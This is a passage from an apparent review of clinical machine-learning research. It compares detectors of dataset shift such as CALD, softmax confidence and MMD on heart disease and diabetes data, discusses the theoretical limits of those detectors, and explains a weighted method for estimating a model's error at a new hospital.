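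Two of the 14 datasets are clinical tables. In the heart disease data, TabPFN's accuracy fell from 82.4% on patients in Cleveland to 66.8% on patients in Hungary. In the diabetes data, its accuracy in predicting readmission rose from 88.6% on emergency admissions to 90.9% on elective admissions. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm when each detector's threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms on familiar batches. An ideal alarm would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

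| Detector | Heart disease, harmful shift | Diabetes, benign shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on model outputs | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MMD | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On these two datasets, CALD raised more alarms for the benign shift than for the harmful one. A simple alarm based on the model's average confidence did as well on heart disease and much better on diabetes, although its results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.42). CALD did better elsewhere. At least one of its two versions detected 99% or more of the batches on each of the other six harmful shifts, and at least one raised no alarm for 92% or more of the batches on four of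 the seven benign shifts. Nguyen and colleagues reasonably conclude that CALD had the best balance over all 14 datasets, but a hospital choosing an alarm for patient records would give more weight to the two clinical tables.

The diabetes shift is labeled benign, but it may be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the largest drop they would expect from chance. If 11.4% of emergency patients and 9.1% of elective patients were readmitted, a rule that always predicts "not readmitted" would have exactly the published accuracies. A model could therefore be more accurate on elective patients even if it ranked them badly or overestimated their risk. Without an AUROC or a calibration error for both groups, readers cannot tell whether the alarms were false.

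Nguyen and colleagues also propose a second condition, that the model's average confidence be lower on the new batch than on the anchor patients. The alarm would go off only if both conditions held, so it could never produce more alarms than CALD alone. TabPFN was slightly more certain about the elective patients than about the emergency patients, so the extra condition would probably have prevented most of the diabetes alarms. However, this condition relies on the model's confidence, which novelty detectors were supposed to check.

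### Limits of alarms that use only inputs

CALD's theory covers only severe shifts. Its main theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between the average anchor loss for familiar batches and for new ones:

gap ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − a term of order T²η².

T is the number of steps, γ measures how strongly the two losses conflict on familiar patients, B is a constant, and ε is the largest cosine similarity between the internal features of known and new patients. The bound is useful only if ε is below γ/B, which in theory happens when the two populations barely overlap. Nguyen and colleagues checked ten benchmarks, and none met this condition. The predicted difference in gradients still appeared on nine of them, but it was weakest or negative on two datasets, one of which was heart disease. Clinical groups usually overlap heavily, so the evidence for CALD in hospitals has to come from experiments.

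The false-alarm guarantee is stronger. With 50 familiar batches, the chance of a false alarm on a new familiar batch is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. This holds only if the hospital fixes the step size in advance. For the results in the table, Nguyen and colleagues instead chose a step size for each dataset using known OOD batches. A fixed step size changed the average detection AUROC over all datasets by 0.005, but on diabetes with TabICL it lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.895.

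Like the Toronto test, all three methods evaluate whole batches, so they cannot flag individual patients. An average hospital in the Toronto study admitted about five patients a day to its medical wards and would need more than three weeks to fill a batch of 128. That is much faster than waiting for enough deaths, but a new disease that affects only a few patients in each batch could go undetected for longer.

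Nguyen and colleagues also list a change in p(y|x) alone as undetectable without outcomes. Suppose a new treatment halves every patient's risk of death but leaves the first-day measurements unchanged. New batches then look exactly like old ones, so the monitor raises alarms at its normal false-alarm rate while the model predicts twice the true risk for every patient. The heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC may be a real example, at least in part. A hospital can confirm this kind of problem only by comparing predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

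### Estimating the error at a new hospital

A hospital considering a model would rather know the model's likely error before anyone uses it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* describes a way to estimate this error from the old hospital's outcomes and the new hospital's inputs. The method also handles outcomes that are missing selectively. For example, if the model predicts a raised troponin level, the old hospital has results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

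An example shows why both problems need correcting. Suppose a model's average error is 0.1 for younger patients and 0.3 for older patients, who make up 30% of patients at the old hospital and 60% at the new one. Doctors at the old hospital test half of the younger patients and a fifth of the older ones.

| Method | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Average over tested patients at the old hospital | 0.13 |
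| Correcting only for who was tested | 0.16 |
| Correcting only for the different age mix | 0.18 |
| Correcting for both | 0.22 (the true value) |

The full correction gives each tested patient at the old hospital the weight

w(x) = [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] / π(x),

where π(x) is the chance that a patient with features x was tested. In the example, this weight is 1.14 for younger patients and 10 for older ones. Large weights make an estimate unstable, so the method also trains a model μ(x) to predict the error from the features. The final estimate is the average of μ(x) over the new hospital's patients, plus the weighted average of the actual error minus μ(x) at the old hospital, with untested patients counted as zero. If μ is accurate, the correction averages out to zero even when the weights are wrong, and accurate weights likewise make up for a poor μ.

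In the eICU experiment with simulated outcomes, the researchers trained the model at the hospital with average demographics and estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, one had a typical age mix but more white patients, and one had older patients. The full method had the least bias at all three. Correcting only for the patient mix overestimated the error, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more strongly on patients' features. The full method's advantage in overall accuracy was smaller. One of the single corrections did about as well at two hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

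The next experiment used real laboratory results, including BNP, troponin and low blood oxygen. For BNP, the full method estimated a substantially larger error at two of the new hospitals than the uncorrected average did. Nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered, so this experiment cannot show which estimate was right.

The method assumes that p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals and that the decision to test depends only on recorded features. The data cannot confirm either assumption. The second is doubtful here because a doctor may order a BNP test for breathlessness, which was not among the model's features (demographics, admission characteristics and type of unit). In simulations that violated either assumption, every estimator became increasingly biased.

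The experiments measured error as the average absolute difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. A hospital that used this measure to choose between models could pick one that underestimates risk. For patients with a true risk of 20%, a model that correctly predicts 20% has an average error of 0.32, while one that predicts no risk has an error of 0.20. The method works with any error measure, so a hospital could instead use the Brier score, which is lowest when the predicted risks are correct.
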